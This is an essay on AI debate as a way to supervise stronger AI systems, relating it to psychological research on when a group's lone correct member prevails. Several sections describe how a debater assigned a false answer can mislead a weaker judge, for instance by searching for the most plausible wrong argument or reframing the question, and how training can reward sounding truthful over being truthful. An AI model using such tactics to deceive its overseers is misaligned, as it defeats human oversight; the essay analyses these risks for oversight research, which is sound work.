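# When Correct Answers Win Arguments: Task Demonstrability as a Limit on AI Debate

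## AI debate and why research on human groups bears on it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. The method works only if the debater with the true answer tends to win. Social psychologists have long studied a similar problem, which is whether a group will adopt the right answer when only one member has it. That depends largely on demonstrability, the extent to which someone can show that an answer is correct to people who did not find it themselves.

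### Supervising work that the supervisor cannot check

Companies train AI assistants partly by having people, or AI models standing in for them, rate the assistants' answers. Training then makes the highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot do this, training teaches a model to sound truthful, which it can do without being truthful.

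Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They consider increasingly difficult tasks, starting with those a person can do, where the system can imitate the person. Next are tasks a person cannot do but can recognise as well done, such as a simulated robot's backflip. For harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person would then have to decide whether it is real, and the criticism may itself be flawed. Debate continues this exchange until one side says something the person can judge.

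People can fail to check an answer correctly for different reasons. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) includes two examples. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law, and designing the best transit system takes more computation than a person can manage. Irving and Askell hold that such questions still have a right answer, which is roughly the one the person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and some warning about their own biases. Debate is supposed to get the judge closer to that answer without unlimited time.

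### One debate, from question to reward

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and over many games each debater learns to do whatever makes winning more likely.

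Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins.

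The debate leaves out most of what could be said about the two places. It follows a single line of argument through a large tree of possible ones, and the hope is that strong debaters will choose the line that decides the answer. For the same reason, the rules are harsher than in ordinary conversation. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because she has in effect conceded that Bali beat Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive human debaters have to answer them all.

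The reward matters more than the verdict on any particular question because debate is mainly a way to train systems. Irving and colleagues note that a trained system can give its opening answer without an opponent arguing back. If training has worked, the system could have defended that answer.

Researchers have since varied almost every part of this design. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Michael and colleagues do the same with human debaters. At the end of their debates, the judge assigns a probability to each answer. Each debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability on that debater's answer. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm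 of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge prolonged the debate. The best possible score is zero. If a judge prolongs the debate twice and finishes 80% confident in the correct answer, the truthful debater scores −0.32, the other debater −2.32 and the judge −0.42. This scoring rewards the judge for reporting honest beliefs without prolonging the debate unnecessarily, and it rewards debaters for persuading the judge whether or not their answers are correct.

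*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design that assigns no sides. One model acts as both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which comments on the solution. A weaker model, the judge, then votes eight times on whether the generator should win. If six votes favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. In one variant, the researchers instruct the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but they leave the rewards unchanged, so the critic still receives more when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is correct.

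### Consultancy, or the debate with one side missing

To measure what the opponent contributes to a debate, Michael and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert. This consultant argues for one of two possible answers, assigned at random, so it may be the wrong one. The consultant is allowed to write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge sees the same amount of argument in both settings. The judge can ask probing questions, but nobody else in the conversation knows enough to contradict the consultant's replies.

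They designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings. An ordinary assistant might sometimes mislead its raters as a side effect of seeking approval, whereas this consultant deliberately tries to mislead them half the time. The comparison is clean because the judge starts from even odds in both debate and consultancy, but this design arguably makes consultancy too easy to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, say that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. They prefer "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it reached itself. Any claim that debate beats consultancy therefore depends on which version the researchers tested, and beating open consultancy is more impressive.

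### The assumption about lying and refuting

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, a debater who lies to a competent opponent can expect to lose, so each side does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. If it is false, the same training rewards whichever system deceives the judge more skilfully.

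Khan and colleagues state the assumption slightly differently, as the claim that telling the truth is easier than lying. The 2018 version can hold when this one fails. A true answer may be so hard to establish from scratch that the truthful debater could not make the case unopposed, even though every lie against it is easy to refute.

Irving and colleagues say that the claim is empirical and may hold in some settings but not others. Their proofs about what ideal debaters could achieve before a judge with limited computing power assume that the judge applies a fixed procedure correctly. The claim fails, for example, when both debaters see the result of a coin toss and the judge never does, because either result is equally easy to assert and neither debater can refute the other. Whether the claim holds also depends on the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already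 believe, so a good refutation may not persuade a judge who already believes the falsehood. Irving and Askell suspected that debate corrects the errors of judges above some level of ability and amplifies the errors of judges below it, but they offered this only as an intuition.

So there is no general answer to whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) instead used formal models of the debate game to study the conditions under which debate tracks the truth. Research on human groups offers another approach, because psychologists have sorted tasks by how easily a correct answer can be demonstrated to others, which is very nearly the property that matters in AI debate.

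### From prime numbers to tram lines

An intellective task has an answer that someone can show to be correct within a shared system such as arithmetic or logic. A judgmental task is a matter of evaluation, taste or opinion, and has no such answer. These are the two ends of a scale. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin worked mostly near the intellective end. His *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (2011) introduces a book about algebra problems, logical reasoning, analogies and vocabulary. The last two show that the shared system need not be formal. It can be English vocabulary, as long as everyone in the group speaks English.

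Few people can tell by looking whether 8,633 is a prime number. It is odd, it does not end in 5 and its digits add up to 20, so the tests that people remember from school for 2, 3 and 5 don't reveal a factor. But once someone points out that 89 times 97 is 8,633, anyone who can multiply can confirm that it isn't prime, regardless of whether the speaker is senior, likeable or outnumbered.

Now change the number to 8,641, which is prime. Nobody can show this in one line. A person working alone would have to try all 24 primes from 2 to 89 and find that none of them divides it. In a debate the burden shifts. The debater who says that 8,641 is not prime will have to name some factors, and if the offer is 83 times 104, the judge multiplies and gets 8,632. One multiplication disposes of the lie, where the full proof needed two dozen divisions. This is the 2018 assumption in its most favourable setting,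 and it shows how a debate can, at least sometimes, make an answer more demonstrable than it would be if its defender had to prove it alone. (A liar who insists that the factors exist but are hard to find is more of a nuisance. With a number this small the judge can reasonably refuse to listen.)

Whether a city should build a tram line is a different sort of question, because only parts of it are nearly intellective. One can check whether a cost estimate adds up and compare a passenger forecast with what happened in similar cities. But suppose the debaters agree on what the line will cost, that it will save commuters ten minutes a day, and that it will remove the parking from a shopping street. They can still disagree about whether to build it, without either having made a mistake that the other could point to, because they weigh the time, money and parking differently. Irving and Askell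 add that what counts as correct can depend on the community in question, so another city with the same figures might rightly decide the other way. A debate could usefully expose a false cost estimate here and still leave the judge with no demonstrably correct verdict to reach.

Tests of debate have tended to use questions near the arithmetic end, because experimenters need to know the right answer to score the judge. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the early experiments with language models used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, while much of life is less clear-cut. Irving and Askell also advise against testing debate on questions where one side can write out a complete proof within the word limit, because the opponent then has nothing to contribute. By that standard, the 8,633 example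 is too easy. Debate is most useful where a demonstration exists but is too long for the judge to read in full.

### The lone correct member and the truthful debater

Suppose five people are discussing whether 8,633 is prime. Four think it is, and the fifth has found its factors, 89 and 97. Psychologists would call her a lone correct member, the only person in the group who has the right answer before discussion begins. The other four perhaps never would have found the factors, but they can check them. If she persuades the others, it will be because the answer is easier to recognise than to find, and because she knows how to present it in a form they can check.

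A truthful debater is in much the same position as the only member of a five-person group who has the correct answer, with the judge in place of the other four. The judge could not have produced the answer, or there would be no need for a debate, and has no independent reason to trust the debater. The debater therefore has to show something that the judge can recognise as right. Irving and Askell suggested something similar in 2019, when they proposed adapting tasks on which psychologists already had results for use in debate. Applying findings about lone correct members to debate is an inference by analogy, since the people in those studies were trying to solve a problem together.

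Some AI researchers also use the word "debate" for a procedure in which several models discuss a question in turn and then take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge. The distinction matters because this procedure, though more like a human problem-solving group, has no separate judge for a truthful debater to convince.

The analogy is imperfect in three main ways. First, group members who are wrong usually still want the right answer and may welcome correction, whereas a debater's opponent is rewarded for winning and so has reason to keep defending an answer it knows is false. Second, the judge starts out neutral, whereas a lone group member with the correct answer has to persuade colleagues who have already settled on a wrong one. Third, neither debater has a majority, so the truthful one does not have to overcome the impression that four people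 are unlikely to all be wrong.

Judges in debate experiments are neutral partly because of how the experiments are designed. Michael and colleagues asked about science-fiction stories that their judges had never read, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. People often already have opinions on questions about the real world. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore designed their study so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. A truthful debater facing one of those judges is in a position much more like the lone member's, except that the debater has one person to persuade instead of four.

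## How many correct members a group needs

Five people are more likely than one to solve a puzzle, even if they never help each other, because any one of them might solve it. To find out what discussion adds, psychologists first had to work out how well groups would do just from having more people.

### When one solver is enough

Suppose each person has probability p of solving a problem alone. A group of n people contains no solver only if all n would have failed, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^n. If a group succeeds whenever it contains at least one solver, its chance of success is

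P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

*Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) applied this formula to an experiment that the psychologist Marjorie Shaw had run some twenty years earlier. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a boat that holds three, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there too. Three of the 21 individuals solved it, and so did three of the five groups. Shaw thought the groups did better because their members interacted.

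With p = 3/21 and n = 4, the formula predicts 46%, while Shaw observed 60%. A larger gap would arise by chance 38% of the time, so the groups may have succeeded simply because they had four members. The result was similar for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, with 33% predicted and 40% observed. The formula failed on the remaining puzzle, another river crossing. No individual solved it, so the predicted rate was zero, but three groups did.

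Lorge and Solomon suggested that members might solve different parts of a problem. In the puzzle about the husbands, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the groups did. Suppose 15% of people can do both halves of a puzzle, 15% only the first half and 15% only the second. A group of four would then succeed 61% of the time, because two people who would each fail alone can succeed together. But Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to match Shaw's results, so the calculation shows only that pooling could explain those results. Shaw also tested only five groups. Two of them solved all three puzzles and two solved none, so a single unusually able group could have changed the results substantially.

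The formula has lasted better as a baseline than as a theory, and Hoppe used it as a baseline in two experiments in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*. A group that beats the baseline has gained something from working together, while one that falls short has probably lost an answer that one of its members had. Lorge and Solomon did not test for such losses because they did not expect to find "an unable majority preventing an able minority from solving the problem" in Shaw's groups, but such a majority is the main danger for a lone correct member.

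### From initial splits to group answers

James Davis's *Group decision and social interaction* (1973) offered the social decision scheme as a way to describe losses as well as gains. This rule gives the probability of each group answer for each split of the members' initial answers. Written as a matrix, it has a row for every possible split and a column for every possible group answer. If five people face a question with one right and one wrong answer, the matrix has six rows, from nobody right to everybody right.

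Let π_i be the probability that exactly i members are right at the start, and d_i the probability that a group with that split ends up right after discussion. The group's chance of ending up right is the sum of π_i × d_i over all six rows. The π values depend on how able the members are. If each member is right with probability p, independently of the others, then π_i = C(5, i) p^i (1 − p)^(5−i), where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of five.

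Under truth wins, one correct member is enough, so d is 1 in every row except the one where nobody is right. This is Lorge and Solomon's formula again. Under truth-supported wins, two correct members are needed and are enough. Under the majority scheme, the group adopts the answer that most members held before discussion, which in a group of five takes three people. (Studies of juries often use a two-thirds majority instead.)

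The other two schemes involve chance. Under proportionality, the probability that the group adopts an answer equals the share of members who hold it, so a lone correct member in a group of five wins one time in five. Under equiprobability, every answer held by at least one member is equally likely to be adopted, however many members hold it. If the members hold only two different answers, a lone correct member wins half the time. Summaries sometimes get these schemes wrong. For example, *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) describes proportionality as a scheme in which a simple majority decides.

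The table shows the full calculation for five members who are each right with probability 0.3. The entries under each scheme are the values of d, and the last row gives the group's overall chance of being right.

| Correct members at the start | Chance of this split | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority | Proportionality | Equiprobability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
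| 1 | 36.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 13.2% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group right overall | | 83% | 47% | 16% | 30% | 42% |

The same five people could be right 83% of the time or 16% of the time, depending only on how they combine their answers. Under the majority scheme, they would do better to pick one member at random, who would be right 30% of the time. The 36-percentage-point gap between truth wins and truth-supported wins comes entirely from the row with one correct member, which is also the most common split.

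### Telling the schemes apart

The independence assumption is often false, because people who went to the same schools tend to make the same mistakes. Experimenters don't need the assumption if they have everyone answer alone first, because they can then count how many members of each group started with the correct answer.

They can then proceed in one of two ways, both described in *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies. They can estimate the matrix directly, by counting how often groups with each split reach each answer. Or they can pick a scheme in advance, calculate how many groups should reach each answer if the scheme is right, and compare that with how many did.

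A scheme can pass the second kind of test for the wrong reasons. In the example above, truth-supported wins predicts that groups will be right 47% of the time, with correct pairs always prevailing and lone correct members never prevailing. But the figure would also be 47% if lone correct members and correct pairs each prevailed 46% of the time. Most rows can't distinguish between the three schemes without chance, because all three predict success when three or more of the five members are right and failure when none are. The three differ only for groups that start with one or two correct members, and truth wins and truth-supported wins differ only for groups that start with one.

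The two rules are even harder to tell apart on easy questions. If each member is right with probability 0.7, fewer than 3% of groups contain a lone correct member. The predicted success rate is then 99.8% under truth wins and 96.9% under truth-supported wins, so among 50 groups we would expect about zero failures under the first rule and one or two under the second. A good overall fit can also mislead. In Massolo and Traversi's first study, which used syllogisms, truth wins matched 79% of the group answers, although groups with a lone correct member were right only 27% of the time. Any claim that truth wins on some task should therefore include the success rate of groups with a lone correct member.

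### Laughlin's experiments

Laughlin and colleagues began with a verbal task. In *Group size, member ability, and social decision schemes on an intellective task* (1975), 510 college students completed part of a difficult test, the Terman Concept Mastery Test, alone. Some then retook it alone, and the others retook it in groups of two to five, each made up of either high scorers or low scorers. Of the nine schemes the researchers had specified in advance, truth-supported wins fitted the results best, especially for larger groups and abler groups.

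A tenth scheme, which the researchers had derived from the results of 240 earlier four-person groups, fitted better still. It combined truth-supported wins with two other features: groups in which nobody had been right sometimes found the correct answer anyway, and a lone correct member faced strong pressure to conform. So the loss that Lorge and Solomon had set aside did occur on questions that had right answers.

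To rule out the possibility that these groups were just unusually conformist, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976), in *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, gave the same groups two tests. The participants were 501 female high school students, who again worked alone first. The Remote Associates Test gives three words and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them, such as "cream" for "ice", "sour" and "whipped". Truth wins fitted best on this test, as the researchers had predicted. On the Otis test, a general test of mental ability, the best-fitting scheme was again a complicated one. Three or four correct members were enough for the group to answer correctly, but a lone correct member met strong pressure to conform. A group that abandoned one member's correct answer on the Otis test would probably have accepted one member's correct answer on the Remote Associates Test.

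The difference makes sense given what the group can check. When somebody says "cream", the others can try it against the three words and see that it fits. But somebody who says that "tergiversate" means to be evasive can't prove it without a dictionary, and three people who vaguely remember something else have little reason to change their minds. If a second person independently remembers the same meaning, that is real evidence, so a second correct member may help by corroborating an answer that the first can't prove.

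Guessing is another explanation for part of the result. On a multiple-choice test, some of the people with the right answer have guessed it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, point out that such people can hardly be expected to demonstrate their answer. A lone correct member is especially likely to have guessed when the question is hard. Some of what looks like conformity may be a guesser sensibly deferring to people who sound as if they know the answer.

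Later studies tested other tasks. Laughlin and Adamopoulos (1980) gave verbal analogies to six-person groups, and Laughlin and Ellis (1986) used mathematical problems. In *Group Cognition*, a review of this literature, Levine and Smith (2013) classify analogies, vocabulary and general knowledge as tasks on which a group needs two correct members. They classify algebra and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as tasks on which one is enough. On this evidence, a truthful debater should do well on algebra but is less likely to do well on vocabulary, because there is no second correct member to support the debater.

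Some tasks contain both kinds of question. Laughlin also studied groups trying to discover a rule about playing cards, such as "diamonds". The experimenter lays down a card that fits the rule, say the four of diamonds. Each member writes down a guess, the group agrees on one, and it then plays a card to test that guess. If the group has guessed "fours" and plays the four of spades, the experimenter says the card doesn't fit, which proves the guess wrong. But several rules usually fit all the cards so far, and nobody can show which of them to try next. Levine and Smith report that groups often chose the one with the most supporters. A majority could therefore delay the correct rule, but that rule still tended to win in the end, because later cards kept refuting wrong rules and could never refute the correct one.

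However, that takes time. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), four-person groups working on similar problems proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best of four people working separately. In a second experiment, with more time and more evidence, the groups matched the best individual.

### Groups that beat their best member

Groups did better than truth wins predicts on one family of problems, called letters-to-numbers problems. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, the solver proposes an expression in letters, such as A + B, and receives the answer in letters. The solver then guesses what one or more letters stand for and learns whether the guess is right. The aim is to work out which digit each letter stands for in as few trials as possible.

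The ten digits add up to 45, so asking for the sum of all ten letters reveals the letters for 4 and 5 in a single trial. The trick is hard to think of but trivial to check, so one member who sees it should have no trouble convincing the others.

Laughlin, Bonner and Miner (2002) reported the result stated in their title, *Groups perform better than the best individuals on Letters-to-Numbers problems*. Laughlin and other colleagues then varied group size in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Groups of three, four and five used more complex equations and needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, but did not differ from one another. Pairs did worse than the larger groups and, according to Scientific American, only as well as two separate people. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than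 Two*, similarly found that groups of three outperformed both pairs and the best individuals on related number puzzles.

A group that could only recognise its best member's solution would have done no better than that member. These groups did better, so they must have been combining ideas, as Lorge and Solomon had suggested for the river-crossing puzzles. We cannot assume AI debate would bring the same gain, because neither side has a reason to build on the other's half-finished ideas.

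### Juries and the strength of numbers

At the other end of the scale, a jury often can't demonstrate that its verdict is correct. A defendant either committed a robbery or didn't, but the jurors may have only conflicting witnesses and their own sense of what counts as reasonable doubt. Experimenters who run mock juries usually have no correct verdict to score against either, so they can measure which faction wins but not whether it was right.

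Davis, Kerr and colleagues (1975), in *The decision processes of 6- and 12-person mock juries*, had 720 college students listen to a simulated rape trial and deliberate. Some juries had to reach a unanimous verdict and others needed only two thirds. Neither the voting rule nor jury size significantly changed the distribution of verdicts, which a two-thirds majority scheme predicted best overall. The social decision scheme can therefore differ from the official voting rule. A jury that must be unanimous can still behave as if eight votes out of twelve decide the case, with the other four members joining the majority during deliberation.

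Real juries show a similar pattern. According to Devine and colleagues, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel (1966) interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed the first ballot in each. The verdict that most jurors favoured on that ballot became the final verdict more than 90% of the time. However, this figure combines narrow majorities with overwhelming ones, and it relies on jurors' memories.

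The majority may also have won for reasons other than its size. The evidence that convinced eight jurors in the courtroom might have convinced the other four later, and Devine and colleagues found that the strength of the evidence strongly and consistently affects verdicts. Levine and Smith give four reasons why a faction's size could itself matter. A larger faction has more arguments and more speaking time, and it can reward or punish the others socially. People in the minority may feel insecure about their opinions. Everyone may also want to finish, which is easiest if the smaller faction gives in.

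Small procedural details can also affect the outcome. Kerr and MacCoun (1985), in *The effects of jury size and polling method*, put 612 students in juries of three, six and twelve to decide armed robbery cases. Larger juries deadlocked more often. In close cases, juries of typical size deadlocked less often when they voted by secret ballot than by show of hands. The polling method should make little difference when a group has just seen the answer worked out, as with 89 multiplied by 97.

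Laboratory studies of juries suggested that a faction for acquittal is more likely to prevail than an equally large faction for conviction. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, write that laboratory juries without a two-thirds majority generally acquit or fail to agree. The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt could explain this, since a juror who favours acquittal only has to raise a doubt. But a few studies of real juries found no such difference or the opposite one. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argue that the way those studies coded their data may have biased their results, so the matter is unsettled.

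An AI debate judge has no majority to follow, so the judge may fall back on prior opinion when a question has no demonstrable answer.

### The rule, and what it leaves out

Laughlin and Ellis drew these results together in 1986. The more demonstrable the correct answer is, the fewer correct members a group needs. One is enough for algebra and two for vocabulary, while questions of judgment tend to require a majority of around two thirds.

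The rule would predict nothing if researchers judged how demonstrable a task is by counting how many correct members a group needs. Levine and Smith's account comes close to this by dividing tasks with demonstrable answers into those whose answers are obvious, where truth wins, and those whose answers are not, where truth needs support. Researchers can best avoid this problem by making the prediction first, as Laughlin and Kerr did for the Remote Associates Test. Even then, the rule only ranks tasks. It can't be used to calculate how often a lone correct member will prevail, say 60% of the time on one task and 35% on another, and one would want such figures before trusting a debate.

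A more serious limitation is that the schemes describe what groups decide, not how they reach the decision. Crott, Werner and Hoffmann note in *A Probabilistic Model of Opinion Change Considering Distance Between Alternatives* that researchers do not usually design them to describe or predict that process. This bothered communication researchers because, as Poole and Seibold observe in *A Comparison of Normative And Interactional Explanations of Group Decision-Making*, their field had assumed that interaction determines what groups decide, and the major psychological theories challenged this. Poole and Seibold therefore tested Davis's model against one based on the interaction itself.

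In each of two five-person groups, one member knows that 8,633 is not prime. In the first group, she writes out 89 × 97 and the others check it. In the second, she tells the others that she is a mathematics teacher, and they take her word for the answer. Both groups started with one correct member and ended with the correct answer, so both count equally as evidence for "truth wins". But if the member had been wrong, the first group would have found the error by checking her multiplication, while the second would have accepted her answer.

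This may not matter much when people are solving a problem together, because the person who sounds most certain is often right. It matters a great deal in a debate, where a debater arguing for a false answer can also sound certain and claim expertise. A truth-wins result in a human group is therefore encouraging for debate only if the correct member won by argument, so experiments like those of Trouche and colleagues, which separate the effect of arguments from that of confidence, are more informative here than another scheme that fits the data well.

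## The four conditions for demonstrating an answer, applied to debate

A correct member can win by argument only if the others are able to follow the argument. Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986 what this takes. On their account, a group can establish that an answer is correct when four conditions hold:

1. The members agree on a conceptual system for solving the problem, such as algebra.
2. They have enough information to solve it within that system.
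3. Members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes one.
4. The member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

### One puzzle and four ways to fail

Trouche and colleagues used a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Anyone who sees this can show it quickly, because a 5-cent ball goes with a $1.05 bat, and the two add up to $1.10. All four conditions hold among adults who accept ordinary arithmetic and have a minute to spare.

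The four conditions can fail one at a time. Suppose a member thinks the question is about what shops really charge, and objects that no shop sells a ball for 5 cents. Repeating the sum won't persuade him, because he isn't disputing it. The first condition fails because he and the others don't share a system.

The second condition fails if the problem omits the statement that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, because a 5-cent ball then fits the facts no better than a 60-cent one. Larson (2010), as quoted on a GitHub discussion page, similarly says that people can demonstrate the solution to a single equation if it has one unknown but not if it has two.

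The third condition fails if the listener is a five-year-old who can't yet add 5 to 105. She may hear the whole explanation and still not understand it.

The fourth condition can fail in several ways. The member with the right answer may have guessed it, explain it badly, not care enough to argue, run out of time, or say nothing at all. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Aramovich and Larson (2013) in which members who were alone in having the right answer tended not to speak up when they weren't very confident in it.

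The puzzle changed in only one of these cases. In the others the people changed, so how demonstrable an answer is depends partly on who is demonstrating it and to whom.

### The judge as listener

The four conditions can also be applied to debate by treating the truthful debater as the lone correct member who demonstrates the answer, and the judge as the listener.

The first condition requires the judge and the truthful debater to agree on what would make an answer correct. Groups usually have this agreement before the discussion or not at all, but in a debate the opponent can attack it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, told their AI debaters to look for a plausible interpretation of the question that would make their assigned answer right. On the bat-and-ball problem, a debater with that instruction might well appeal to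 shop prices to defend a wrong answer.

The second condition becomes stricter because only information that the judge can access and trust counts. The judge can't rely on a debater's report of the facts the way members of a group who all want the right answer can rely on each other's. If only the debaters can see how much more the bat costs than the ball, one can report $1.00 and the other 90 cents, and the judge can't tell who is right, just as with the coin toss that only the debaters saw.

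The third condition is worded almost the same way for debate, but it is harder to meet because a judge may be much less able than the debaters. Members of a problem-solving group usually have similar ability.

The fourth condition is that the debater with the correct answer has the motivation, ability and time to demonstrate it, and debate meets some parts of this better than others. Debate more or less guarantees motivation, since a debater is rewarded for winning and can't stay silent for lack of confidence. Ability is less certain, because a system may reach a correct answer without having a short justification for it. Time is limited by the word limit and the judge's patience, and the opponent can use up both.

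### What the conditions leave out

All four conditions concern the correct answer, and none covers an opponent who builds a counterfeit demonstration, an argument that looks like a proof to this listener but isn't one. A judge who accepts any argument that sounds reasonable meets the third condition perfectly, because she will recognise a correct solution whenever someone shows her one. But she will also accept incorrect solutions that sound reasonable.

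Recognising a correct solution can be read to include telling it apart from incorrect ones, but the condition then covers two abilities, and people can have one without the other. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* scored them separately. The groups matched only the second-best individual at finding correct rules, but they matched the best individual at rejecting rules that the evidence had ruled out. Rejecting errors was easier there, probably because the groups could see the evidence against them.

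It can also be the harder part. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, asked 239 Argentinian students, working alone or in groups of three to five, whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically. One argument was, in effect, that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises allow every writer to be a famous woman. This was one of two invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Individuals judged an average of 1.22 of the two correctly and groups only 0.99, although groups did better on the valid arguments.

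Logic is about as intellective as a task can be, yet discussion seems to have made people do worse when the wrong answer looked right. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.014 suggests, because Massolo and colleagues counted the 120 people in groups as separate observations, although each group gave a single joint answer. In a second study, with 115 students, discussion again failed to improve judgments of the invalid arguments.

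Nobody in those groups was trying to mislead the others. A person who says the ball costs 10 cents is reporting what came to mind. A debater assigned the same answer can search through many bad arguments for the one that works best on this judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prepared their false answers in much this way. They asked a language model to draft at least three wrong solutions to each school mathematics problem and pick the most plausible. They asked for conceptual errors because an AI with a calculator would be unlikely to add two numbers wrong.

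Debate therefore also requires the true case to look stronger to the judge than the best false case the opponent can find.

### A toy model

A toy model shows how much depends on that comparison. Its numbers are invented and don't estimate anything about real debates.

Give each case a strength, meaning how convincing it looks to this judge on average. On any one occasion, the judge perceives each strength with a random error and picks the case that seems stronger. The two errors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The difference that the judge perceives is therefore the gap between the two strengths plus an error with variance 2, and the chance of a correct verdict is

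P(correct) = Φ(gap/√2)

The gap is the strength of the true case minus the strength of the best false case, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The last column of the table shows results for a more careful judge who halves the standard deviation of each error.

| Gap | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with half the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 99.8% |
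| 1 | 76% | 92% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 36% | 24% |

In the formula, the strength of the true case matters only through its gap over the false case. A true case of strength 9 wins only 36% of the time against a false case of strength 9.5, while a true case of strength 1 wins 92% of the time against a false case of strength −1. A judge needs a gap of about 2.3 to be right 95% of the time and about 3.3 to be right 99% of the time.

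The bottom row is worrying because extra care makes the judge less accurate. Care removes only her random errors, which occasionally led her to the right answer. Rereading the transcript won't remove a systematic mistake, such as trusting any argument that contains precise figures, because that mistake is part of how strong the false case looks to her and so counts towards the gap.

A judge's errors in rating the two sides are unlikely to be independent. A judge who finds all medical arguments convincing, for example, will overrate both sides, and those errors cancel out. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 84% correct verdicts, compared with 76% if they are independent.

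The model also treats the two strengths as fixed, but each debater tries to reduce the other's. The simplest remedy is to measure the gap after both sides have replied. "The bat costs $1.00, so the ball must cost 10 cents" sounds fine until somebody points out that the bat would then cost only 90 cents more than the ball. Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which in this model means that replies will usually leave the gap positive.

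### Measuring the truthful advantage

Nobody can observe the gap directly, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a quantity researchers can compute, the agent score difference. It measures the truthful advantage, which is how much better a debater does with a judge when arguing for the true answer than for a false one.

The researchers run the same procedure twice on each question. In one run the AI system argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer probability p_T. In the other run it argues for the false answer, and the judge ends up giving the false answer probability p_F. Then

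agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes the agent with probability 0.8 when it tells the truth and 0.6 when it lies, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. Here the judge favours whichever answer she heard defended. If the agent argues for each answer half the time, she is right only half the time, but the agent still gets a higher reward for telling the truth, and the reward is what matters for training.

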